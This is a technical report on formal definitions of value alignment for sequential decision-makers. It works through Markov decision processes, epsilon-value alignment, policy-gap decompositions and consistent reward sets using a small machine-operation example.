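# Formal definitions of value alignment for sequential decision-makers

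## Decisions, rewards and values: the background

An artificial agent is value-aligned if its goals and behaviour match what the people it serves want. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) starts from the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines for AI development, which call for assurance that a system's goals and behaviour "align with human values throughout their operation". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda from the AI company DeepMind, frames nearly the same idea as the question of how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". The general term for the person or group whose wishes count is the *principal*.

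Both phrasings are clear enough for conversation but too loose for a proof or a test, because they don't specify what counts as a match or how far an agent may fall short before it stops being aligned. Leike and colleagues trace the worry about alignment back through Norbert Wiener's warnings of 1960 to Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and they credit Dewey (2011) with the first formal treatment.

An agent that acts only once is aligned if it picks the option its principal likes best. For an agent that acts over many steps, the definition has to score its whole way of acting by everything that results, because an action can bring an immediate benefit and ruin everything that follows, or do some harm now and help much later. In the game of Go, nobody can tell from the final result which earlier moves won the match, a difficulty that Leike and colleagues call the credit assignment problem. They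 also recall a move by DeepMind's program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that turned the game. A principal who graded each move by whether it looked sensible would have marked that one as a mistake.

### The Markov decision process

The usual model for sequential decision-making is the Markov decision process, whose mathematics comes from the 1950s. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Richard Bellman (1954) described a problem in which a few quantities determine the state of a physical system, and a decision-maker has to choose at certain times what to do with it. The problem in *A Markovian decision process* (Bellman, 1957) arose from the replacement of industrial equipment, which is similar to the example below.

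A Markov decision process has five parts:

- a set of states, $\mathcal{S}$, the situations in which the agent can find itself;
- a set of actions, $\mathcal{A}$;
- a transition rule, $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that the next state is $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward function, $R(s,a)$, a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a discount factor, $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

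Transitions can be uncertain. In *Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of MIT teaching notes, an old machine washes and paints objects. When it tries to paint a clean object, the object ends up painted with probability 0.8, still clean with probability 0.1, and covered in rusty dust with probability 0.1.

The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. This restricts what can count as a state. If a machine wears down a little with every hasty run, the state must record the wear as well as whether the machine is working. The definitions that follow also assume that the agent can see which state it is in. Leike and colleagues use a more general model, in which the agent receives only observations and must act on the whole history of what it has seen and done.

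A much smaller machine is enough to show how the definitions work. An agent operates it for a principal. Every transition is deterministic, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| W (working) | careful | 1 | W |
| W | quick | 0.9 | W |
| W | shortcut | 2 | B |
| B (broken) | any | 0 | B |
| X (blocked) | repair | −1 | W |
| X | idle | 0 | X |

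The shortcut doubles the reward for one step but permanently breaks the machine. No action in W or B leads to X, so only an agent that starts in X ever encounters a blocked machine.

Rewards here depend on both the state and the action taken in it, as they do in the MIT notes. Brown and colleagues make them depend on the state alone and write $R(s)$. The difference is mostly notational, because a modeller can include the last action in the state and reward that, though the reward then arrives one step later.

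### Policies and discounting

A *policy*, $\pi$, is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. "In W, always choose careful" is a policy for that state, and so is "toss a coin between careful and quick". Jamieson, in lectures on reinforcement learning at the University of Washington, defines policies more broadly, letting the choice depend on the entire history, and calls a policy *stationary* if it depends only on the current state. Stationary policies are enough for the machine.

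Following a policy produces a stream of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and the agent's score is the discounted sum

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step later, 0.81 after two steps and about 0.35 after ten. One reason to discount is that undiscounted totals can be infinite when there is no last step. In an example from the MIT notes, a policy that earns 1 per step and a policy that earns 2 per step both have infinite totals, so we can't use the totals to tell that the second is better.

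The same notes give two interpretations of $\gamma$. The first comes from economics, where money today is worth more than the same amount next week. The second treats $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the process ends at each step. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) describes this as a constant risk of moving permanently to a "death" state without reward. Under this interpretation, the machine in the example has a one-in-ten chance of stopping at each step, whatever the agent does, and an expected life of $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$ steps.

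### The value of a policy

The *value* of a state under a policy, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. "Expected" means averaged over the randomness in both the transitions and the policy's choices. The *state-action value*, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent first takes action $a$ in $s$, whether or not $\pi$ would choose it, and then follows $\pi$.

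The two are linked, because everything after the first step is just the same problem again from the next state:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s'), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a).$$

The first sum averages the values of the possible next states, each weighted by its probability. The second averages over the actions the policy might take. Together these are the Bellman equations for a fixed policy. For a finite process they are linear equations with one unknown per state, and a computer can usually solve them directly.

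The policy that always chooses quick in W has a value $v$ there that satisfies $v = 0.9 + 0.9v$, so $v = 9$. If the agent makes one careful run and then always chooses quick, the state-action value is $1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.1$. A policy that takes the shortcut at once gets 2 and then nothing, so its value in W is 2.

The rewards and the discount factor determine how large these numbers can be. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, as in Jamieson's lectures, every value lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. The machine's rewards run from −1 to 2, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ its values all lie between −10 and 20.

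### Optimal values

The *optimal value* $V^*(s)$ is the largest value that any policy achieves from $s$. The *optimal state-action value* $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected sum from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. They satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a), \qquad Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s').$$

The only change from the equations for a fixed policy is that $\max_a$, the largest value among the available actions, replaces the average over the policy's actions. Although $V^*$ appears on both sides, the optimal values are the equation's only solution, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. We can therefore guess which action is best, compute the resulting values, and check that no other action gives a higher one.

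Start with B. Every action there pays 0 and stays in B, so $V^*(B) = 0 + 0.9\,V^*(B)$, which only $V^*(B) = 0$ satisfies.

In W, guess that careful is best. Then $V^*(W) = 1 + 0.9\,V^*(W)$, which gives $V^*(W) = 10$. Now check the alternatives:

$$Q^*(W,\text{quick}) = 0.9 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.9, \qquad Q^*(W,\text{shortcut}) = 2 + 0.9 \times 0 = 2.$$

Neither value exceeds 10, so the guess was right. The figure for quick is 9.9, while the policy of always choosing quick has value 9, because $Q^*$ is calculated for one quick run followed only by careful ones.

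If repair is best in X, it gives a reward of −1 and leads to W, so $V^*(X) = -1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$. Idling for one step before repairing gives $Q^*(X,\text{idle}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$, which is less than 8, so this assumption holds too. Idling forever would give a total of 0.

Larger processes need a procedure such as value iteration, which the MIT notes describe. It sets all values to zero and then repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the optimality equation. For W this produces 2, then 2.8, then 3.52, and the values approach 10. These are the best achievable scores from W with one, two and three steps left. With one step left, the best action in W is the shortcut, because an agent loses nothing by breaking a machine that will be scrapped tomorrow. Without a fixed end date, an agent in W faces the same future at every step, so the best action no longer depends on the time.

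All this assumes that the table of rewards and transitions is known. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents through reward, usually has to work without it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the method as a search for an approximately optimal policy through interaction with the environment, without a fully specified model. The search is for an approximation because, in most realistic problems, nobody can compute the optimum, even though an analyst can define it.

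According to *Reinforcement Learning*, any finite process has an optimal policy that picks one definite action in each state. The MIT notes state the theorem in a form that matters for alignment. Some stationary policy does at least as well as every other policy *from every state at once*, so nobody has to trade a good result from W against a good result from X. Flemming (2024), in *Notes on finite MDPs, Bellman equations and policy improvement à la Sutton/Barto*, supplies proofs about these processes that the standard textbook leaves out. A process may have several optimal policies, but they all have the same values. For example, if quick also gave a reward of 1, any mixture of careful and quick would be optimal in W.

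### What the reward function stands for

These equations hold wherever $R$ comes from. Using them to define alignment requires a further assumption, that $R$ expresses what the principal wants, so that the principal would prefer a policy with a higher value under $R$. A reward function that does this is the *intended objective*. Brown and colleagues build on this assumption. They define values "with respect to a reward function" and suppose that the human has one, though perhaps only implicitly. The person may be able to say which of two courses of action is better without being able to write the function down. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a paper about agents that confuse what a person wants as a means with what the person wants for its own sake, likewise uses a reward function to express human preferences over policies.

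That paper ranks policies by their average reward per step over unlimited time, with no discounting, which can hide delays. Consider an agent that, in X, repairs the machine with a probability of only one in a hundred at each step, and runs it carefully once it works. Its long-run average is 1 per step, the same as for an agent that repairs at once, because both eventually reach W and stay there. Under discounting with $\gamma = 0.9$, the slow agent's value in X is about 0.73 and the prompt agent's is 8, so a principal who minds the delay needs the discounted measure.

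The size of $\gamma$ matters just as much. Running carefully forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the shortcut is worth 2, so for any $\gamma$ below one half the shortcut becomes the best action in W. In X, repair is then no longer worthwhile, and the optimal policy leaves the machine blocked. With the same rewards, an agent that wrecks the machine would then be doing what the principal wanted. The assumption therefore has to cover the discount factor as well as the rewards. In the example, this means that the principal really does weigh the next step at nine tenths of the current one.

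It is a strong assumption that a reward function expresses what a person intends, and this report later questions whether one can. Under this assumption, assessing alignment means comparing the value of the agent's policy with the optimal value and deciding how large a shortfall, ε, to tolerate.

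## The value gap and the epsilon-alignment criterion

Brown and colleagues turn this comparison into a definition. Given a reward function $R$ that expresses what the human wants, they call a policy $\pi$ *ε-value aligned* in an environment if and only if

$$V^*(s) - V^\pi(s) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

The difference on the left is the *policy gap*, the total loss the principal can expect if the agent follows $\pi$ from $s$ instead of an optimal policy. When ε is 0, the policy is *exactly aligned*, meaning it is optimal from every state. A positive ε allows for agents that reason imperfectly or whose own reward function is slightly wrong.

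An agent that always chooses quick in W and repairs the machine in X has values of 9 and 7.1 in those states, compared with optimal values of 10 and 8. The gaps are 1 in W, 0.9 in X and 0 in B, so this agent is epsilon-aligned for ε = 1 but not for ε = 0.95.

The inequality predates its use in alignment. Turner's (2022) doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives it as the traditional definition of an ε-optimal policy. It becomes a definition of alignment because $R$ belongs to the human rather than the agent. For example, an agent that maximizes only its next reward will always take the shortcut in W, which is optimal by its own measure but leaves a gap of 8 by the principal's.

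Alignment also depends on the environment, and Brown and colleagues count the transition rule and the discount factor as parts of it. A policy can therefore stop being aligned without any change in the agent. Suppose that parts wear out and a quick run now breaks the machine one time in ten. "Always quick" then has a value of $0.9/0.19 \approx 4.74$ in W. Careful runs still have a value of 10, so the gap has grown from 1 to 5.26.

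### Splitting the gap in two

A policy can lose value through the action it takes now and through what it does afterwards. The *one-step gap*, $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, is the cost of taking action $a$ once and acting optimally from then on. For the machine, these costs are:

| State | Action | One-step gap |
|---|---|---|
| W | careful | 0 |
| W | quick | 0.1 |
| W | shortcut | 8 |
| X | repair | 0 |
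| X | idle | 0.8 |
| B | any | 0 |

The *continuation gap*, $Q^*(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the further cost of following $\pi$ after that first action instead of an optimal policy. The policy gap is the average of their sum over the actions that $\pi$ takes:

$$V^*(s) - V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\big(V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)\big) + \big(Q^*(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

The proof is that $Q^*(s,a)$ cancels inside the brackets and the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the policy's own actions is $V^\pi(s)$. For "always quick" in W, the one-step gap is $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$ and the continuation gap is $9.9 - 9 = 0.9$, which add up to 1.

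Most of that loss is in the continuation. A one-step gap measures the loss from a single deviation, which can be much smaller than the loss from deviating repeatedly. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with an agent that has an endless supply of cake. Eating a slice gives a reward of 1, but half the time it sends the agent to a bad state permanently. Abstaining gives no reward and changes nothing. An agent that eats once and then abstains forever loses a small amount, $c$. An agent that eats whenever it can loses $c/(1-\gamma/2)$, which is about $1.8c$ when $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent whose choices depend only on the current state can't plan to eat one slice and then stop.

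### How one-step gaps add up

The continuation gap is made of policy gaps from later states. $Q^*(s,a)$ and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ include the same immediate reward and the same chances of reaching each next state, so their difference is

$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[V^*(s') - V^\pi(s')\big].$$

Each policy gap on the right splits into a one-step gap and a continuation gap in its turn. Repeating the substitution pushes the remaining continuation gap further and further into the future, where discounting shrinks it to nothing. Only one-step gaps are left:

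$$V^*(s) - V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)\right].$$

The expectation is over the states and actions that the agent encounters when it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The policy gap is therefore the expected discounted sum of the one-step gaps above, treated as penalties in place of the original rewards.

This is a special case of what researchers now call the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved for any two policies. For policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ it reads

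$$V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\pi'}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(Q^{\pi'}(s_t,a_t) - V^{\pi'}(s_t)\big)\right].$$

The term in brackets is the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is to take that action once and then return to $\pi'$ than to follow $\pi'$ throughout. If we let $\pi'$ be an optimal policy and reverse the signs, we get the sum of fines.

If no action that the agent takes has a one-step gap above some number $\delta$, the policy gap is at most

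$$\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \cdots = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, losses of up to $\delta$ per decision can add up to a value gap of at most $10\delta$. Two agents reach this limit exactly: "always quick" loses 0.1 at every step, for a total of 1, and an agent that idles in X forever loses 0.8 at every step, for a total of 8. The bound is far too pessimistic for the shortcut. It allows a gap of 80, but the agent loses 8 only once and then stays in B, where it loses nothing more.

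The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is most dangerous when decisions come quickly. Bellemare and colleagues tested their method on a simulated bicycle that an agent has to balance and ride to a goal one kilometre away. The agent makes a decision every hundredth of a second, and a typical successful ride takes 50,000 or more decisions. When they used the standard method with a coarse approximation of the values, the early policies circled the goal forever. Circling for another hundredth of a second loses almost no value if the agent then heads straight for the goal, so grading each decision separately would reveal hardly any fault in an agent that never arrives.

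### Why comparing state-action values is not enough

Comparing $Q^\pi$ with $Q^*$ gives a weaker definition of alignment than comparing state values, even though $Q^\pi$ covers every action in every state. If the policy gap is at most ε everywhere, the formula for the continuation gap shows that $Q^\pi$ falls short of $Q^*$ by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. But $Q^\pi$ can be close to $Q^*$ for every action in every state while the policy gap is large in some state.

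Suppose we change one entry in the machine's table so that idling in X leads to B instead of back to X. No action now leads into X, so the agent can be there only at the start. Suppose also that a policy is careful in W and idles in X. Repairing in X and then following this policy gives $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$, which is also the optimal state-action value. Idling in X gives 0 under both this policy and optimal play, because the machine ends up in B. The entries for W and B match as well, so $Q^\pi = Q^*$ for every state and action. But the policy's value in X is 0, while the optimal value is 8.

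Comparing $Q^\pi$ with $Q^*$ misses the mistake because $Q^\pi(s,a)$ fixes the first action and follows the policy only from the next state onwards. The action the policy takes in $s$ therefore affects this value only if the process can return to $s$. In the original machine it can, since idling leads from X back to X, and the comparison finds a shortfall of 7.2 for idling. The true gap is 8, because it also includes the one-step gap of 0.8, which the comparison leaves out.

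### Every state, or only the likely ones

Brown and colleagues require a small gap in every state. Much of reinforcement learning instead scores a policy by its average value over a starting distribution $D$, the probabilities with which the process begins in each state, and Kakade and Langford take this as the agent's goal. The corresponding criterion is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\big[V^*(s) - V^\pi(s)\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

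An agent that is careful in W and idles forever in X has a gap of 8 in X, but its start-state gap can be much smaller. If the process always starts in W, the agent never reaches X and its start-state gap is 0. If one start in a hundred is in X, the start-state gap is 0.08, and the agent passes a test with ε = 0.1 even though it is useless whenever the machine is blocked.

If the value gap is at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, the average gap is at most $\varepsilon$ for any starting distribution. Conversely, if every state has a starting probability of at least $m$, an average gap of $\varepsilon$ guarantees only that the gap in each state is at most $\varepsilon/m$. This bound is $3\varepsilon$ for three equally likely states, but $10^6\varepsilon$ for a million, which is too loose to be useful.

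Which version is better depends mainly on how far the principal trusts the model. The transition table has no route from W to X, but a real machine can jam for reasons that nobody wrote down, or a person can hand it over already blocked. The every-state criterion covers these cases without anyone having to predict them. Its drawbacks are that an agent can fail because of its behavior in a state that will never occur, and that nobody can examine every state of a large process. If the machine really does always start in W, the agent's behavior in X makes no practical difference.

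A start-state score is also insensitive to improvements in states that the agent seldom reaches, even when a good policy needs them. Kakade and Langford regard this drawback as fundamental for learning methods that improve the score step by step. Suppose an agent starts in X, idles there, and would take the shortcut if it ever reached W. Its value in X is 0. Correcting its behaviour in W alone changes nothing, because it never gets there. Correcting its behaviour in X alone raises the value to only $-1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 0.8$. The optimum is 8, so most of the loss comes from its behaviour in W.

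Applying the lemma in the other direction shows where that loss occurs. Along the optimal path from X, the agent's policy misses an advantage of 0.8 by not repairing and another 0.8 at each later step by not choosing careful in W, for a discounted total of 8. Kakade and Langford therefore bound the final gap using the largest ratio between how often an optimal policy visits a state and how often the agent's policy does, and that ratio is infinite here.

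Their remedy is to train from a more even spread of starting states. One of their examples is a row of states with a goal at one end, where two of the three actions lead away from the goal. With 50 states, an agent choosing at random needs about $10^{15}$ steps on average to reach the goal, so it learns almost nothing when it begins from the usual start. An optimal policy is best under every starting distribution, but if the agent is limited to a restricted class of policies, the one that scores best on the even spread may do poorly from the states where the process actually begins.

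### Total loss and loss per step

A total gap depends on how far ahead the principal looks, even when the agent's behavior stays the same. In W, "always quick" has a gap of $0.1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1 when $\gamma = 0.9$, 10 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and 100 when $\gamma = 0.999$.

Turner avoids this growth by multiplying values by $1-\gamma$, which turns a discounted total into a discounted average per step. Kakade and Langford scale their values in the same way. Turner also starts counting from the next state, because the rewards in the thesis depend only on the current state and the agent's present choice can't affect the reward it is already collecting. Under those assumptions, a total gap of ε corresponds to $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon/\gamma$ on Turner's scale. (The thesis prints the conversion as $\varepsilon/(\gamma(1-\gamma))$, but its own equations give the smaller figure.)

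Because the machine's rewards depend on actions, the simplest version of the gap is $(1-\gamma)\,[V^*(s) - V^\pi(s)]$. "Always quick" in W then has a gap of 0.1 for every $\gamma$, which is the difference in reward between a careful run and a quick one. This is easier to interpret than a total and makes it possible to compare agents that work over different horizons.

The per-step version penalizes temporary losses much less. For the slow agent that repairs a blocked machine with a probability of one in a hundred at each step, the total gap in X approaches 99 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, about one lost careful run for each of the 99 steps it idles on average. Its per-step gap approaches 0. Turner proves more generally that at $\gamma = 1$, the policies with a per-step gap of zero are those with the best long-run average, and that some of them are not optimal by the stricter standard. Permanent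 damage still leaves a per-step gap. For the shortcut, this gap is 0.8 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and rises towards 1 as $\gamma$ does.

For a fixed $\gamma$, the choice between the total and the per-step gap changes only the units of ε, but it matters when ε stays constant and $\gamma$ varies.

### What a small gap can hide

The every-state criterion takes the worst case over states, but it still averages over luck. Consider an agent that takes the shortcut in W with probability 0.01 and is careful the rest of the time. Its value satisfies

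$$v = 0.01 \times 2 + 0.99 \times (1 + 0.9v), \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = \frac{1.01}{0.109} \approx 9.27.$$

The gap is about 0.73, smaller than the gap of 1 for "always quick". An agent that is slightly wasteful but never does any damage therefore counts as worse aligned than one that occasionally breaks the machine. The probability that the second agent breaks it within 100 steps is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

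The figure is low because fines are rare and later ones are heavily discounted. At each visit to W, the agent has a 0.01 probability of being fined 8, an average of 0.08 per visit. A loss at step 100 counts for less than 0.00003 times the same loss today.

Once the machine is in B, every policy has a gap of zero, because the gap compares a policy with the best that can be done from the current state, and nothing of value can be achieved from B. If we measured the gap only after the breakdown, we would therefore classify any agent as exactly aligned. Checking the gap at W as well avoids this, which is a good reason not to limit the criterion to the states where an agent ends up.

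A defender of the criterion can answer that the small gap correctly reflects the intended objective, which assigns a breakdown a loss of 8, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of a breakdown matters little. If a breakdown also injures someone, the reward table is incomplete. Adding a penalty of 100 to the shortcut raises its one-step gap to 108 and the risky agent's policy gap to about 9.9. The same argument applies to the cake example. An agent that always eats will almost surely end up in the bad state, and its gap is tiny only because the reward for the cake nearly offsets the harm. If that outcome would horrify the principal, the reward values are wrong.

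This answer is sound as far as it goes, but it also depends on where the discount factor came from. If $1-\gamma$ is a real chance that the process ends at each step, the machine seldom lasts for 100 steps, and the agent breaks it before the end only about 9% of the time. The figure of 63% would then be beside the point. If the machine will in fact run for years and the modeller picked 0.9 because the sums converge nicely, 63% is the figure that matters and the gap of 0.73 is misleading. A modest change in $\gamma$ is enough to reverse the ranking of the two agents:

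| Discount factor | Gap in W, always quick | Gap in W, shortcut once in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 3.03 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 49.2 |

The two gaps are equal at $\gamma \approx 0.924$.

### Choosing ε

The meaning of ε depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the optimal policies, but it multiplies every value gap by ten. A threshold of ε = 1 must then become ε = 10 to accept the same agents, even though neither their behaviour nor the principal's wishes have changed.

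Dividing the gap by the difference in value between the best and worst policies gives a ratio that doesn't change when the rewards are put in different units or a constant is added to all of them. In W that difference is $10 - 2 = 8$ and the gap for "always quick" is 1, so the ratio is one eighth. In B all policies are equally good, so the ratio is undefined. A percentage of the optimal value is also unaffected by a change of units, but it does change when a constant is added. "Always quick" falls short by 10% in W. If every reward in the table rises by 9, including those in B, every policy gains 90 points, so preferences between policies and the gap of 1 stay the same. But the optimal value in W rises to 100, and the shortfall becomes 1%.

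A limit can also be so loose that every policy passes. Turner shows that this happens once the per-step ε reaches the difference between the largest and smallest possible rewards. That difference is 3 for the machine, or 30 as a total with $\gamma = 0.9$. But a total limit of 8 is already too loose, because no policy has a gap above 8 in any state of the machine. Even an agent that breaks the machine on the first step would count as aligned.

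ε is more meaningful when it is set in terms the principal can picture. One careful run is worth 1, so ε = 1 means the principal accepts a loss equivalent to one careful run today. This is clear enough as a budget for waste, but it works badly as a limit on danger because it allows an agent to take the shortcut with a probability of up to 1.4% at every step.

Tightening ε limits the danger only by also forbidding much harmless behavior. To keep the chance of a breakdown within 100 steps to 1%, the agent can take the shortcut only about once in 10,000 runs, which is a gap of roughly 0.008. An agent that never takes the shortcut but sometimes chooses quick has a gap equal to the fraction of its runs that are quick, so with ε = 0.008 it would fail if it chose quick on more than 0.8% of its runs. As long as $R$ assigns the same values to the two losses, no ε allows frequent, slightly worse work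 while ruling out rare destruction.

### Limits on individual states

One response is to keep the overall score and add a condition on each state the agent passes through. Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation*, develop this for a simulated drought. A tanker lorry carries water to four villages of 25, 260, 1,000 and 1,050 people, and the value considered is fairness. They score each state as one minus the Gini index (a standard measure of inequality) of the water available per person, so 1 is perfect equality. They rate a course of action by its average score. They point out that a good average can include a period when some people have too little water for their basic needs.

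They add two conditions. A course of action is *τ-constrained* if every state it enters scores at least $\tau$. It is *ε-local* if each next state scores within ε of the best score that any available action could reach in one step. This ε differs from the one in Brown and colleagues' definition because it limits only the shortfall in the next state's score, regardless of what follows.

The first condition distinguishes the two agents that a single policy gap does not. If W has a score of 1, B and X have scores of 0, and $\tau = 0.5$, an agent that always chooses quick in W passes because it never leaves W. An agent that takes the shortcut once in a hundred runs fails, however small its policy gap, because some of its possible futures enter B. In X, repairing is admissible but idling is not.

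The results in the water simulation are more mixed. With ε = 0.1 and $\tau = 0.7$, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compared three policies from one standard starting point. A policy that always made the next state as fair as possible averaged about 0.71, fell below the threshold many times, and never visited the village of 25 people. A policy trained for long-run average fairness within the ε-local limit averaged 0.842 and fell below the threshold once. When a penalty for violations was added during training, the average was 0.03 lower, at 0.812, but the policy never fell below the threshold in that run.

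The results were less clear-cut over 1,000 random starting points. The two policies trained under restrictions spent about 5.6% of their steps below the threshold, while a policy trained without restrictions, but still confined to ε-local actions when it ran, spent 3.65% there and had a better average. When the team tightened ε to 0.01 without retraining, the policy trained with the penalty had violations on 3.56% of steps, compared with at least 18% for those trained without it. These figures come from one simulated road map, and some of the random starts may already have been below the threshold. Still, they show that penalising violations in training does not rule them out.

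*HAVA* (2025), a design for combining rules with reward, intervenes more directly. It carries out the agent's chosen action if that action is in a permitted set, and otherwise carries out the closest permitted action. It also tracks the agent's reputation and includes it in the state. If such a filter replaced every shortcut with a careful run, the agent that takes the shortcut once in a hundred would have a policy gap of zero in W. But this would be the gap for the agent and filter combined, and removing the filter would restore the agent's original gap.

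Limits on states also require the principal to specify which states are unacceptable, in addition to what is worth pursuing. These limits can be impossible to satisfy. Every action from B leads back to B, so no action is admissible there. If even a careful run had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the machine, no policy could guarantee staying out of B when starting from W. The condition would then have to allow some small probability of failure, which the principal would have to choose.

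## What a gap of zero requires

Setting ε to zero avoids the problem of choosing a threshold, because a loss of zero is zero in any units. It also turns a condition on the agent's whole future into a condition on single actions. In a finite process, a policy has a gap of zero in every state exactly when, in every state, it gives positive probability only to actions that maximise $Q^*$.

To prove this, suppose first that $\pi$ takes only maximising actions. Each of them satisfies $Q^*(s,a) = V^*(s)$, so its one-step gap is zero. The policy gap is the expected discounted sum of the one-step gaps, so it is also zero wherever the agent starts.

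For the other direction, suppose the policy gap is zero in every state. That gap is the average, over the policy's own actions, of the one-step gap plus the continuation gap. The one-step gap cannot be negative because $V^*(s)$ is the largest of the $Q^*(s,a)$, and the continuation gap cannot be negative because no policy does better after action $a$ than an optimal one. An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if every number with positive weight is zero, so every action that $\pi$ might take has a one-step gap of zero and therefore maximises $Q^*$.

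The machine's exactly aligned policies are the ones that always choose careful in W and repair in X. They can do anything in B. An agent that takes the shortcut one time in a billion has a gap of only about 0.00000008 in W, but it isn't exactly aligned.

Because the condition applies to each state separately, an agent that follows one exactly aligned policy in some states and another in the rest is still exactly aligned. For any positive ε, however, mixing policies whose gaps are at most ε can produce a larger gap. For example, "Always quick" with prompt repairs has a gap of at most 1 in every state. So does an agent that is always careful in W but repairs a blocked machine with a probability of only 0.42 at each step, which gives it a gap of about 0.97 in X. An agent that combines the quick runs of the first with the slow repairs of the second has a gap of about 1.76 in X.

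### States the agent never reaches

The theorem requires the right action in every state, including states that the agent will never see. If only one starting state $s$ matters, the requirement is weaker. When the gap in $s$ is zero, every action the policy might take there has a continuation gap of zero. The continuation gap is $\gamma$ times the average policy gap in the next states, so the policy gap is also zero in every state the agent might enter next. By the same argument, it is zero in every state the agent can reach from $s$ by following the policy.

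A gap of zero from $s$ therefore means that the policy acts optimally in every state it can itself reach from $s$. It does not restrict what the policy does in any other state. For example, a careful agent that starts in W never reaches X, so its gap from W does not depend on what it would do in X.

Averaging over starting states is also less of a problem when the average gap is exactly zero, because the gap must then be zero in every possible starting state, however unlikely.

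### Aligned policies and aligned reward functions

So far, the question has been whether a policy is aligned. A designer may know the agent's objective, $R'$, better than its policy, and would like to know whether pursuing $R'$ is good enough by the measure of $R$. Write $\mathrm{OPT}(R)$ for the set of all policies that are optimal under $R$ in a given environment. Brown and colleagues show that an agent that acts optimally under $R'$ is exactly aligned if

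$$\mathrm{OPT}(R') \subseteq \mathrm{OPT}(R).$$

If the agent might follow any policy in $\mathrm{OPT}(R')$, the condition $\mathrm{OPT}(R') \subseteq \mathrm{OPT}(R)$ is also necessary, because a policy outside $\mathrm{OPT}(R)$ has a positive gap somewhere. The condition is stronger than necessary if the designer knows which policy in $\mathrm{OPT}(R')$ the agent will pick, since only that policy has to belong to $\mathrm{OPT}(R)$.

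The relation isn't symmetric. Suppose a second principal assigns a reward of 1 to every run, careful or quick. An agent that optimises the machine's original rewards always chooses careful runs, so the second principal's gap is zero. But an agent that optimises the second principal's rewards may always choose quick runs, which leaves the original principal with a gap of 1.

It is tempting to check a proxy by asking whether the behaviour we want is optimal under it. That question comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Brown and colleagues call this the *consistent reward set*:

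$$\mathrm{CRS}(\pi) = \{R' \mid \pi \in \mathrm{OPT}(R')\}.$$

Membership is fairly easy to check because nobody has to find the best policy first. It is enough that no single departure from $\pi$, followed by a return to $\pi$, would pay under $R'$. In symbols, $V^\pi(s) \ge Q^\pi(s,a)$ for every state and action, with both values calculated from $R'$. If this holds, $V^\pi$ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation for $R'$, and that equation has only one solution. For rewards that depend on the state alone, Brown and colleagues give Ng and Russell's condition in matrix form:

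$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R' \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Here $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ are the tables of transition probabilities under $\pi$ and under always taking $a$. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R'$ is the list of values $V^\pi(s)$, so each row of the inequality compares the expected value of the next state under $\pi$ with that after taking $a$.

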